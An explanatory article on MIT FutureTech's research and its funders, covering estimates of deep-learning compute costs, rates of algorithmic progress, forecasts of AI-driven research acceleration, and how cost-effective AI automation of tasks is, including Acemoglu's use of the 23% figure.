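# MIT FutureTech's influence on AI forecasting and governance debates

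## MIT FutureTech and the quantities it estimates

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that measures how fast computing and artificial intelligence improve, what the improvement costs, and how it affects work and economic growth. Its director, Neil Thompson, has a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics. The group's best-known estimates concern how much computation a better AI model needs, how quickly better algorithms reduce that need, and what share of work employers would save money by automating.

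### The group and its funders

FutureTech is part of both CSAIL, MIT's laboratory for computer science and AI, and the Initiative on the Digital Economy, a research program in the Sloan School of Management. *Neil Thompson*, the Initiative's profile of FutureTech's director, gives 2019 as the founding year and credits the group with more than 110 researchers and over $25 million in funding. CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project* describes a later start, saying that Thompson would use a new $13 million grant to "launch" FutureTech and would officially announce it at a two-day workshop. Both accounts are probably right, with a small team working from 2019 and the larger project starting with the grant in 2022.

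MIT FutureTech's staff list had about 90 current names in April 2026, including affiliated professors and 20 undergraduates, so the figure of 110 researchers does not mean 110 full-time staff. About half are economists and half are computer scientists and engineers. Thompson explained the mix in a public conversation in June 2026, the transcript of which Brookings published as *AI and Economic Mobility*. He said that economists who describe AI as it is today cannot see where the technology is heading, while people impressed by the technology tend to assume that it will spread everywhere at once, though economics can teach a good deal about how slowly firms adopt new technology.

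Most of the traceable money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. It lists four grants for Thompson's research under its program on risks from advanced AI: $550,688 in 2020, $13,277,348 in 2022, $2,911,324 in 2023 and $3,600,000 in 2025. They total about $20.3 million, or roughly four fifths of $25 million if both totals count the same money. The largest grant was made in March 2022 to pay for new staff and a bigger lab over four years, according to Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In a job advertisement for a post starting in 2024, MIT FutureTech called itself one of Open Philanthropy's ten largest grantees in global catastrophic risk and AI governance.

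The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy also names Google, IBM, Amazon, Accenture, Microsoft and Los Alamos National Laboratory as research partners. MIT FutureTech lists Accenture and IBM among its funders, along with the National Science Foundation, the MIT-Air Force AI Accelerator and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The group therefore takes support both from a philanthropy concerned about catastrophic AI and from firms that sell AI. Readers who find a FutureTech figure in a policy argument may want to know about both kinds of support, though neither makes the figure wrong.

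### The question after Moore's law

MIT CSAIL describes Thompson's work on the end of Moore's Law as the inspiration for FutureTech. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every year or two. It did for decades, and people whose work depended on computers got faster ones without any effort of their own. Manufacturers are now close to the physical and economic limits of shrinking transistors. If chips stop improving quickly, progress will have to come from better software, better algorithms, more specialized chips or larger budgets.

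Open Philanthropy described three projects on that question under its first grant: learning how algorithmic improvement affects economic growth, gathering data on the performance and compute use of machine learning methods, and estimating what deep learning projects cost. (Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, the method behind current AI systems.) These projects cover much of what the group later became known for. In the podcast interview *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), Thompson described the group as studying what drives AI progress and what effects AI will have, with some work specifically on AI risk.

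### The link with Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI models and forecasts their progress, is often mentioned alongside FutureTech. According to its *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who recorded the details of hundreds of machine learning models, and became an organization after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute did well. MIT FutureTech also lists that paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, among its publications.

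The two groups also share people. Epoch named Thompson as an advisor in its founding announcement, and its *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* still listed him as research advisor in March 2026. FutureTech lists Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's seven founders, among its alumni. Besiroglu and Anson Ho, another founder, led the groups' best-known joint work, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. MIT CSAIL lists the other authors as four people from Epoch, Carl Guo of CSAIL (also a FutureTech alumnus), David Atkinson of Northeastern University, and Thompson.

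Epoch's tie to MIT is more personal than institutional. Epoch's announcement at first mentioned MIT as a collaborator, but Epoch then removed the name, explaining in a footnote that it worked with individual researchers there and had no permission to imply a partnership with the institution. An author who cites both "Epoch" and "MIT" for the same rate of algorithmic progress may well be citing one paper twice, and so double counting the evidence.

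### Compute, scaling laws and algorithmic progress

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. For language models, this is approximately six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

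A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to the compute, data or parameters that went into training it. For language models the error is usually the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen; lower is better. The formula is typically a power law. If *E* is the error, *C* the compute, and *a* and *k* are constants that researchers estimate from data, then

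*E* = *a* × *C*^(−1/*k*), so that *C*₂ / *C*₁ = (*E*₁ / *E*₂)^*k*.

Suppose performance is one divided by the error, and compute grows as the 9th power of performance (*k* = 9). Halving the error doubles performance, which takes 2⁹ = 512 times the compute. Halving it again takes another factor of 512, or 262,144 times the original amount. Even cutting the error by 10% takes about 2.6 times the compute.

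If chips doubled the compute that a dollar buys every two years, a developer with a fixed budget would wait nine doublings, or 18 years, to get 512 times as much compute. The end of Moore's law makes that wait longer. A developer who does not want to wait has to spend more or find better algorithms.

Misestimating the exponent *k* by one doubles or halves the factor, which is 256 for *k* = 8 and 1,024 for *k* = 10. Many fitted laws also include a floor, a level of error that no amount of compute removes. Near the floor, each further gain takes more compute than the simple formula implies.

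Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a certain loss takes 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 5 × 10²³ the next, algorithms have become twice as efficient. Researchers rarely observe this directly because hardly anyone retrains a series of models with each year's methods. The joint paper with Epoch instead gathered data on more than 200 language models going back to 2012 and fitted a scaling law with an added term for algorithmic improvement over time.

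Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A developer who uses four times the compute, with methods twice as efficient, has eight times the effective compute. This calculation implicitly assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for a small model as for a large one. Some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger share the more compute a developer uses. For example, an innovation might halve the compute needed for a small model but cut it by nine tenths for a large one, so no single multiplier would describe it.

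Thompson used a car analogy with Brookings that shows why the group separates these sources of progress. People would admire a car industry whose product got better every year at about the same price. They would be less impressed if the Model T gave way to a Lexus at three times the price, then to a BMW and a Ferrari, because someone would have to pay for that progress.

### Exposure and cost

The group's work on jobs similarly distinguishes AI exposure from cost-effective automation. A task is exposed if AI could technically do it, whatever the cost. Automating it is cost-effective if it saves the employer more in wages than the system costs to build and run.

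Take an invented case. A laundry employs someone who spends an hour a day checking hotel sheets for stains. At $20 an hour and 250 working days, the task costs $5,000 a year. A camera system could do it just as well, so the task is exposed. The system costs $60,000 to build and lasts five years, which comes to $12,000 a year, and running it costs another $2,000 a year at each site. The single laundry would pay $14,000 to save $5,000, and sensibly keeps its employee. A chain of 20 laundries builds the system once. It pays $12,000 plus 20 × $2,000, or $52,000 a year, and saves $100,000. With *n* sites the system pays for itself when

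5,000*n* > 12,000 + 2,000*n*,

that is, from the fifth laundry on. Nothing about the technology differs between the two businesses.

In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), Thompson and Damian Saccocio, the group's partnerships coordinator, make the same argument with a bread factory and a corner bakery. They also explain why the calculation changes with newer systems. A general-purpose language model, which its developer sells by the token, costs much less to start using than a custom vision system. If the laundry could set up its system for $6,000 instead of $60,000, the yearly bill for one site would fall to $3,200 and even the single laundry would automate. But the calculation should also include the cost of checking and correcting the system's work, and they warn that going from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step.

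### How an estimate can fail

An estimate of this kind can fail in three quite different ways, and critics of a forecast often run them together.

The estimate can be wrong because the data are thin, the formula has the wrong shape, or two causes moved together too closely to separate statistically. For example, using an exponent of 9 when the true value is 8 doubles the estimate of the computation needed to halve a model's error. Better data on the same models would show the mistake.

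An estimate can be right when it is published and badly out of date two years later because the conditions it assumed have changed. The laundry calculation was correct at a setup cost of $60,000 but useless once the cost fell to $6,000. It is therefore useful to check whether the authors named the condition and said what would follow if it changed.

Readers can also misunderstand what a number measures. A headline can present a share of the wages for one class of tasks as a share of all jobs. Readers can also mistake a rate of progress in predicting text for a rate of progress in AI generally, although Ho said the joint paper's approach does not measure progress on downstream tasks such as coding and math. In these cases the original figure may be sound, and new data would not help because the mistake is in how the figure is described.

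### Kinds of evidence

FutureTech produces its estimates with very different methods, and the method partly determines how exposed an estimate is to each failure.

Much of the work on AI progress is statistical analysis of published models. Researchers record the compute, release dates and scores of systems that others have trained, then fit a relation between them. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and the joint paper with Epoch take this approach, as does a May 2026 paper, summarized by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, on whether leading developers have a "secret sauce". That paper used 809 models from 2022 to 2025 and gave each developer its own term in the equation, to capture any advantage that developer has at equal compute. The data in such studies cover real systems at full scale, but compute and algorithms improved over the same years and were not randomly assigned,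 which makes their effects hard to separate.

Training experiments avoid that problem. Researchers train models with and without a given innovation and compare the compute each version needs to reach the same loss. The group's work on scale-dependent progress relies on experiments like these. They isolate the innovation's effect much better, but a university cannot afford to train the largest models, so researchers have to extrapolate from small ones.

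Mathematical models derive conclusions from assumptions. One example is FutureTech's argument about meek models, its name for AI models trained or run on a small, fixed budget. Another, from March 2026, treats automation as a matter of degree. In it, a firm chooses the level of AI accuracy that minimizes its costs, which can lead to no automation, full automation, or work shared between people and AI. Such a model can be mathematically correct even if its assumptions are unrealistic. Cost models, such as the one in *Beyond AI Exposure*, compare wages with the price of building and running an AI system. They are the most likely of the group's outputs to become outdated, because those prices change quickly.

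The group also collects human judgments. In one project, experienced workers graded AI output on tasks from their own fields. In a Delphi study from late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Participants in a Delphi study usually see a summary of the group's answers before they answer again. While the workers graded actual pieces of work, the experts gave opinions about harms that have mostly not happened yet. Agreement among them is evidence of what experts believe, not a measured probability.

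Finally, the group reviews existing literature. For a study of how fast algorithms improve, the researchers went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 papers. The group also drew on existing documents to build the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks. The repository can be judged by whether it omits important risks and whether people who organize their work around it find its categories useful. It makes no predictions, so later events cannot refute it as they can refute a growth rate.

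## Estimates of computing costs and algorithmic progress

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the earliest and most pessimistic of FutureTech's well-known estimates, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued that deep learning had improved largely because researchers kept using more compute, and warned that they would soon be unable to afford to continue. Later studies measured how quickly better algorithms reduce the need for compute, but reached different conclusions about the speed and cause of that reduction.

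### What a lower error rate costs

The 2020 argument starts from theory. Improving a statistical model's performance by a factor of *p* requires at least *p*² times as much data. The leading image models of the time had more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters had to grow with the data. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it must increase by a factor of at least *p*² × *p*² = *p*⁴. A tenfold improvement would take at least 10,000 times the compute.

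Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers on five tasks to find out how much compute researchers had used in practice, but many papers did not report it. The best data came from ImageNet, a test in which a model identifies the object in a photograph. Compute on ImageNet had grown with about the 9th power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Halving the error would take 128 times the compute at the low end of that interval and about 15,000 times at the high end. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that reaching an error rate of 5% would take 100,000 times more compute.

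A year later, *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) presented the result to readers of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and added a projection that error would fall to 5% by 2025 if recent gains continued. It estimated that training a model that accurate would take 10²⁸ FLOP, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. The article illustrated the trend with NASNet-A, a 2018 model that made half as many errors as AlexNet, the breakthrough model of 2012, but used more than 1,000 times the compute. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase, and the rest came from running more processors for longer.

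Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues revised the original paper in 2022, after collecting about 1,500 papers. In the revision, compute explained 71% of the variation in ImageNet performance, up from 43%, and the exponent rose to about 12. (The regression table has 12.1 and the text 12.5, apparently because the authors rounded the slope.) Yet by the new estimate, reaching the 5% target would take only 567 times more compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP, and would cost about $1 billion.

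The target did not become more expensive despite the higher exponent, partly because the best error rate had already fallen to 9%. The other reason seems to be that the projections use a different measure of compute, calculated from the chips used and the training time, and the exponent for that measure fell from about 14 to 10.8 between the two versions. With an exponent of 10.8, cutting the error from 9% to 5% takes (9/5)^10.8, or about 570, times as much compute. An exponent of 12.1 would give about 1,200.

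The paper's exponential curve matched the data roughly as well and put the same target at 10³⁰ FLOP and $100 trillion. The evidence that lower error takes far more compute is good, but the dollar figures depend heavily on which curve one picks.

### Testing the 2025 forecast

CoCa, the best ImageNet model in the 2022 revision, had an error rate of 9.0%, which corresponds to about 10²³ FLOP on the revision's fitted curve. No model appears to have reached 5% by the end of 2025, but this is a weak test. Some ImageNet photographs have wrong or debatable labels, so a correct answer can count as an error. More compute does not remove these errors, and a plain power law does not account for them. Researchers had also turned to language models, and nobody had much reason to spend a billion dollars on image classification.

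The claim that such costs would be prohibitive has proved less accurate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put the largest language-model training runs at about 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost $100 million at the prices in the 2022 revision, which assume V100 chips from 2017. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year. At that pace, developers would go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months, reaching the amount that the revision prices at $1 billion by roughly 2026. Developers can recover such costs from the millions of users of a general-purpose language model, but not from an image classifier built for one test.

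Thompson and colleagues did not expect the projected trend to continue unchanged. They wrote that deep learning could not reach the targets "without substantial efficiency improvements", and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or accept slower progress. That condition makes their warning hard to refute, because continued progress can always be attributed to sufficient efficiency gains.

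When the paper's ImageNet regression included a time trend, three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, better algorithms alone would cut the error rate from 9% to 5% in about 12 years, or about four if compute also grew 4.2-fold a year. The paper correctly concluded that algorithmic gains at this pace did not relieve the growing need for compute, but it underestimated how much companies would be willing to spend.

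### Gwern's objection

Six days after the 2020 paper's date, the pseudonymous writer Gwern complained that it ignored almost all the literature on controlled scaling experiments. In these experiments, researchers train one kind of model at many sizes and keep everything else the same, so any difference in performance must come from scale. Models from a thousand separate papers, by contrast, differ in data, algorithms and tuning as well as compute.

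The 2022 revision has a new section on these experiments, though it does not mention Gwern. Thompson and colleagues reply that a controlled study covers only the designs its authors try, and so misses innovation elsewhere in the field. They also argue that shrinking a good model can mislead researchers, because if the small versions are very bad, the curve is steep and the design looks as if it scales well. NASNet's reported results imply an exponent of only 5.3. If that exponent had held at larger sizes, a NASNet with the compute of one of the largest vision models would have had an error rate of 6.85%, more than two points better than the record, but no such model appeared.

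The NASNet example is persuasive, but the EfficientNet comparison in the same section complicates the reply. EfficientNet models stay at or near the record at most sizes, and their exponent is 12.3, against 12.2 for the field. A controlled study of a competitive design therefore produces nearly the same exponent as the survey of papers. Gwern was right that the first version should have dealt with this literature, though doing so might not have changed its exponent much.

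### Halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues, in the joint paper with Epoch AI, looked at algorithms directly. They started from a standard scaling law in which the loss *L* depends on the number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Here *E* is the floor, and *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted constants. The authors then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The equation thus allows a 2023 model to perform as if it were larger, and had more training text, than an identical model from 2015. If *T*_N and *T*_D are the times in which better algorithms double effective parameters and effective data, the doubling time for effective compute is

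*T*_C = 1 / (1/*T*_N + 1/*T*_D).

For example, doubling times of 24 months for parameters and 12 months for data would give 8 months for compute.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" draws on 231 models, the ones with enough usable information among more than 400 that had been tested on three standard text datasets. It compares about 90 versions of an equation relating a model's loss to its size, training data and publication year, checking how well each version predicts models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Policy papers have tended to cite the eight-month figure without the interval.

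The 2020 paper's rate, tenfold in three years, equals a halving about every 11 months, well inside the interval. The agreement is encouraging because the two studies cover different tasks. The joint paper also supports the older claim that compute mattered most. It attributes 60 to 95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

They were more cautious about the total gain. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also warned that some innovations might help only at large scale, which their main equation does not allow for.

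Another weakness is the assumption that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. In a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter post, a contributor to the joint paper called this assumption "clearly false". The economist Parker Whitfill had argued that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The contributor described this as potentially devastating for the paper.

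### Looking for the gains in experiments

Gundlach and colleagues, a FutureTech team, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by training models. They took a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. They also trained LSTMs, an older design that processes text one word at a time. At small scale, the transformer needed only 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM. From the literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested would add less than another factor of ten, for a total gain below 100-fold.

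The missing gains appeared when they varied the scale. At a loss of 5.3 the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold, but at the more demanding loss of 4.4 it was 26-fold. In a scaling law of the form *a* × *C*^(−1/*k*), with the floor subtracted, 1/*k* was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows in proportion to

*C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ *C*^0.39,

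or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in its compute. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP multiplies the advantage by roughly 500. These are controlled experiments of the kind Gwern had asked for, and the transformer's *k* of 10.8 is not far from the ImageNet exponents, although loss and classification error are different quantities.

The other large change whose benefit depends on scale was in how developers divided compute between parameters and training data. Until 2022, they followed a rule that put most extra compute into more parameters. Researchers at DeepMind then showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a finding known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The correction saves little compute on a small model but reduces the compute needed at the 2025 frontier nearly tenfold.

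Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.23-fold a year. They attributed 89% of it to scale-dependent changes, and 91% when they extended the calculation to 2025. These shares are logarithmic because efficiency gains multiply. The scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. If this is right, much of what looked like steady progress from new algorithms came from developers applying two ideas with ever more compute. Someone training a meek model, on a small fixed budget, would have gained far less.

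The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Compared with an LSTM, a modern transformer seems to improve exponentially as compute grows. But a "mixture-of-experts" transformer, which uses only part of its network for each token, has a roughly constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues say the joint paper's total is 3.18 times theirs, but their total covers 11 years of progress and the joint paper figure they use covers nine. If the computing needed halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, the gain would be about 54,000-fold, nearly eight times their figure. Better data, which they did not test experimentally, might explain some of the gap.

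The extrapolation is a bigger worry, because the conclusions reach to 10²³ FLOP although no training run exceeded about 10¹⁸ and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷. The paper's November 2026 revision added a sensitivity analysis, which starts from a lower total gain of 3,360-fold. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% shifts that total to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each case. The experiments are therefore good evidence that efficiency depends on scale, though weak evidence about how large the effect is in a frontier model.

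### Faster estimates

The newsletter post's author gave a best guess of tenfold a year, well above any of these figures.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet results from published papers | 2.2-fold | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models | 2.7-fold (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3) | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training experiments, extrapolated | 2.23-fold | 10 months |
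| Epoch AI | One author's judgment from several studies | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 3.6 months |

The rows measure slightly different things. The tenfold guess includes better data as well as better algorithms, and it covers post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. It also draws on studies that score models by their capabilities instead of their loss. Some of these studies measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls, which can give very misleading results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which, taken literally, implies a 5¹²-fold improvement per year, or about 244 million-fold.

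The author also doubted the tenfold figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between two models with fairly similar designs. The post attributes this difference to a combination of scale-dependent innovations and much better training data, some of it generated by other models.

### The 2026 loss data

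In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss, measured on unseen text from OpenAI's codebase, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This acceleration needs explaining if the 2020 paper is read as a prediction that progress would be slowing by now. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka concluded in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining was still improving, and he welcomed the data as rare evidence from a closed lab.

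Adding "seven times" to the table above would be a mistake because loss falls when developers use more compute as well as when they find better algorithms or data, and these figures do not separate the causes. They also come from one company and one kind of text. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

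In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered another, unexciting explanation for the jump. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of research, and the company could then quickly use compute it had not yet exploited. The commenter did not claim to know that this was true, but thought that any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

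### Forecasts of self-improving AI

These rates matter to forecasters partly because of a possible feedback loop. If AI systems could do AI research, they might find better algorithms. Those would make the systems more capable or more numerous, which would speed up the research again. Whether this loop accelerates or dies out depends on the returns to research, which forecasters usually express as a number *r*, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1, and existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

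According to Epoch AI, many of those estimates use the joint paper's rate, rounded to threefold a year. Suppose research effort quadruples in a year, which is two doublings. If efficiency triples, that is 1.58 doublings, so *r* is 1.58 / 2, or 0.79. If efficiency rises tenfold, *r* is 1.66. In this hypothetical case, replacing the older rate with the newer guess turns a loop that fizzles out into one that accelerates.

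The FutureTech experiments, by contrast, suggest a lower *r*. If half of the tenfold gain came from larger training runs, research effort would account for only half the doublings, and *r* would drop to 0.83. The models that forecasters had been using attributed algorithmic progress to research effort alone, or to research effort and compute for experiments, but not to growth in training compute. AI systems doing research might therefore speed up progress less than those models implied if they could not also obtain much larger training runs.

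Automated researchers might get around that bottleneck by finding innovations that work well without more compute, or by improving the data and training tasks, where the evidence for scale dependence is weaker. The break in OpenAI's loss trend could have come from AI-assisted research or from the catching up that gw described, so it does not settle the matter. The Epoch AI post concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than its author previously thought, but still gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in a single year.

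## Estimates of which tasks are worth automating

FutureTech's best-known work on jobs starts from the same steep cost curves. If each further reduction in errors costs much more than the last, an employer may sensibly keep workers on tasks that AI could technically do. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined this for computer vision, software that interprets images. They estimated that the tasks worth automating account for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks that AI could do. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu then used that figure in estimating that AI will raise productivity only modestly.

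### Pricing a camera system

The researchers began with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into tasks. They picked out 190 work activities that computer vision might take over, such as inspecting items for damage, then checked the 1,922 matching task descriptions by hand and kept 420 as vision tasks. They included interpreting an ultrasound image but not operating the ultrasound machine.

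The researchers then asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker must be to count as fit for it. Their online survey collected an average of nine answers per task. It reached no suitable respondents for 33 tasks, so they used the average from the other tasks.

Engineering a system that accurate costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year in maintenance, whatever the task. Both figures come from a single case study of a system that made forecasts rather than interpreting images. Data and training costs depend on the accuracy required, and the paper's formula implies that halving the permitted errors takes about 320 times as many training examples. For the roughly 40% of tasks that need more than 95% accuracy, the authors had to extrapolate. Running the finished system costs very little, with processor time at 34 cents an hour.

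The paper compares this price with the cost of labor over five years. Its example is a bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients for spoilage. A camera system that did this perfectly would save

5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year,

which the paper rounds to $14,000. With benefits added and future savings discounted at 5% a year, as in the full model, that comes to about $95,000 over five years. Engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million. The business would need some 150 bakers to break even, before paying for any data.

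Across the economy, 36% of jobs include at least one exposed vision task, but only 8% include one that the employer would save money by automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of US labor compensation outside farming, and those worth automating account for 0.4%. The widely cited 23% is the share of vision-task compensation that is worth automating, not a share of all jobs or wages. Dividing 0.4% by 1.6% gives 25% rather than 23% because the published figures are rounded.

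"Beyond AI Exposure" presents its 23% estimate as specific to one set of prices and tests other assumptions. Changing one cost at a time never raised the share of vision-task pay worth automating above 33%. In a "bare-bones" case, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached 49%. It would be 88% if a single system could serve every employer in the country, but the researchers doubted that vendors would reach that scale soon, because signing up thousands of firms is slow and many firms keep their data private. The paper also projects that if system costs fell by half every year, the share would reach 50% by 2026, but if they fell by 10% a year, it would still be below 50% in 2042.

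### Acemoglu's sum

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025; first circulated in 2024) estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital. It used a version of Hulten's theorem. If AI makes individual tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

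To get the share affected, Acemoglu combined two studies. One, on language models, implied that 19.9% of tasks were exposed. *Beyond AI Exposure* supplied the fraction of exposed tasks worth automating. With an average cost saving of 14.4%, the calculation is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or a gain of 0.66% over ten years. The arithmetic is right. AI affects about 4.6% of tasks, and productivity grows by less than 0.07% a year as a result.

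The gain is proportional to the 23%, so it is easy to see what a different share would do.

| Share of exposed tasks worth automating | Case in *Beyond AI Exposure* | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Main estimate | 0.66% |
| 33% | Most favorable change to a single cost | 0.95% |
| 49% | Bare-bones system | 1.40% |
| 88% | One system for the whole economy | 2.52% |
| 100% | Every exposed task (not a case in the paper) | 2.87% |

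Replacing the vision figure can therefore at most quadruple the estimate, to 2.9%. Anyone who expects AI to transform economic growth has to dispute the other two numbers or the formula itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, mainly disputes the formula. It objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's economic effects but leaves out the most important channels. For example, the formula does not account for AI that speeds up scientific research.

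The table also simplifies by holding the cost saving fixed. A task that has only just become worth automating saves a firm almost nothing, so adding many such tasks would lower the average saving. But cheaper AI would also raise the saving on tasks that firms had already automated. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### From vision to language

A more basic problem is that the calculation multiplies a share of tasks exposed to language models by a fraction estimated for custom vision systems. That fraction is low mainly because each firm has to spend over a million dollars before it can use its system. Few chatbot users have that upfront cost. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* points out that people can use new generative AI capabilities as soon as they come out, without buying expensive hardware and sometimes for free.

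Svanberg and colleagues anticipated the objection. They accepted that language models transfer between settings better than vision models do, and that firms already hold plenty of text to train them on. But they replied that specialized work would still require fine-tuning, or further training on a firm's own material, such as product information, and called for research into how many language tasks need no fine-tuning. They also cited the group's own 2020 paper in predicting that general-purpose models would improve more slowly as training costs rose, a prediction that has held up poorly, at least for language models.

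Even the bare-bones case probably understates the change, because it still includes $122,840 a year for maintenance, about six times what the bakery could save. A general-purpose model that could judge ingredients from a phone photograph would save the bakery money if it cost less than about $21,000 a year, including the time spent checking its answers. The 23% figure may well have been a fair estimate for custom vision systems in 2023, but it is a poor guide to language models in 2026.

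FutureTech's complaint that exposure is a weak predictor of adoption has held up better. Brookings compared exposure with actual use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot and found little correlation, so removing the upfront cost has not been enough to make firms use AI wherever they could. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) builds an index that also includes workers' productivity relative to their pay and the cost of using AI. The index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in adoption between occupations, against 14% for exposure alone. Some of that advantage comes from the method, which infers the cost of AI partly from who has adopted it, but the gap is still large.

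FutureTech has continued to make its argument about upfront costs. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy listed a paper by the same five authors on May 22, 2026. The entry repeats the 2024 conclusion that job displacement will be "substantial, but also gradual" and gives no new percentage. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, builds a general theory of automation around the fixed cost of each task, such as training or fine-tuning a model, and again uses computer vision to quantify the theory.

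*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, March 2026) made a larger revision. The 2024 paper assumed that a system either replaces people on a task or does not, while the new model lets the firm choose how accurate a system to buy. Because the last few points of accuracy are the most expensive, the firm often does best to buy a less accurate system and leave the remaining work to people. Under this model, about 11% of the pay for exposed vision tasks is worth automating at the firm level, mostly through partial automation. That is less than half the earlier figure, although the two are not strictly comparable because the new model counts partial savings.

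Li and colleagues argue that people and machines will often share tasks permanently, but this depends on whether one firm or many pay for the system's accuracy. They also say that when many firms share a system, a better model becomes worth buying, and the firms that adopt it typically automate the large majority of the task. Because developers sell language models to many firms at once, the case for lasting partial automation looks weaker for these models than for custom vision systems.

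### Grading AI on real tasks

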